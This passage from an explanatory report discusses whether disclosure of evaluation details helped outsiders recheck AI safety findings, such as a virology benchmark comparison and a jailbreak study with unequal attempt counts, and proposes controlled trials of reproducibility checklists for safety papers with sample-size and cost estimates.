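### Did disclosure help anyone recheck a safety finding?

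Two cases from earlier sections come close to replications of prominent safety results. In each, an outsider made progress because of one disclosed detail.

In the virology case, o3 outscored o1 on SecureBio's harder version of the test but not on OpenAI's. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, so readers can see that the two results don't contradict each other. Without that detail, they might have suspected an error. To make the comparison, SecureBio also needed access to both models and the test itself, which it already had.

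In the other case, Chouldechova and colleagues showed that a comparison of two jailbreaks was unfair because one had far more attempts per request. Readers could not have discovered this if the number of attempts had been missing.

Both examples show that disclosure can help people correct a misleading conclusion, but not that a checklist prompted the disclosure. The recheck worked in both cases, so they don't indicate how often researchers give up because a detail is missing.

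### How to test a checklist on safety papers

Navaie proposes two studies that could supply the missing evidence. The first would match safety papers that follow the ECAISA practices with similar papers that don't, then compare how often other researchers replicated their results or corrected errors in them. This would measure the outcomes that matter most, but careful researchers are more likely both to follow the practices and to get sound results, so any difference might not be due to the practices. The second is the controlled trial mentioned earlier, which would reduce this problem, especially if the organisers randomly chose which projects had to follow ECAISA.

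NeurIPS already requires a checklist, so a trial there could test the five extra questions that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for safety claims. The trial could require these questions for a randomly selected half of the safety papers. Suppose the results of 50% of safety papers can currently be reproduced, and the questions would raise this to 70%. The trial would then need about 93 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

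The model fees would be affordable. Angermeir and colleagues spent about $590 repeating parts of five studies, mostly on one study. At the same average cost, repeating 186 papers this way would cost roughly $22,000. The researchers' time would cost far more, and some papers would depend on models that outsiders can't use. The organisers would have to count those papers as failures to rerun, or the trial would look more successful because it excluded the hardest cases.

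A third group could answer the same five questions and have somebody check the answers before acceptance. Comparing this group with the one whose answers nobody checked would show whether enforcement makes the difference, which the *PLOS ONE* and Nature studies can't show.
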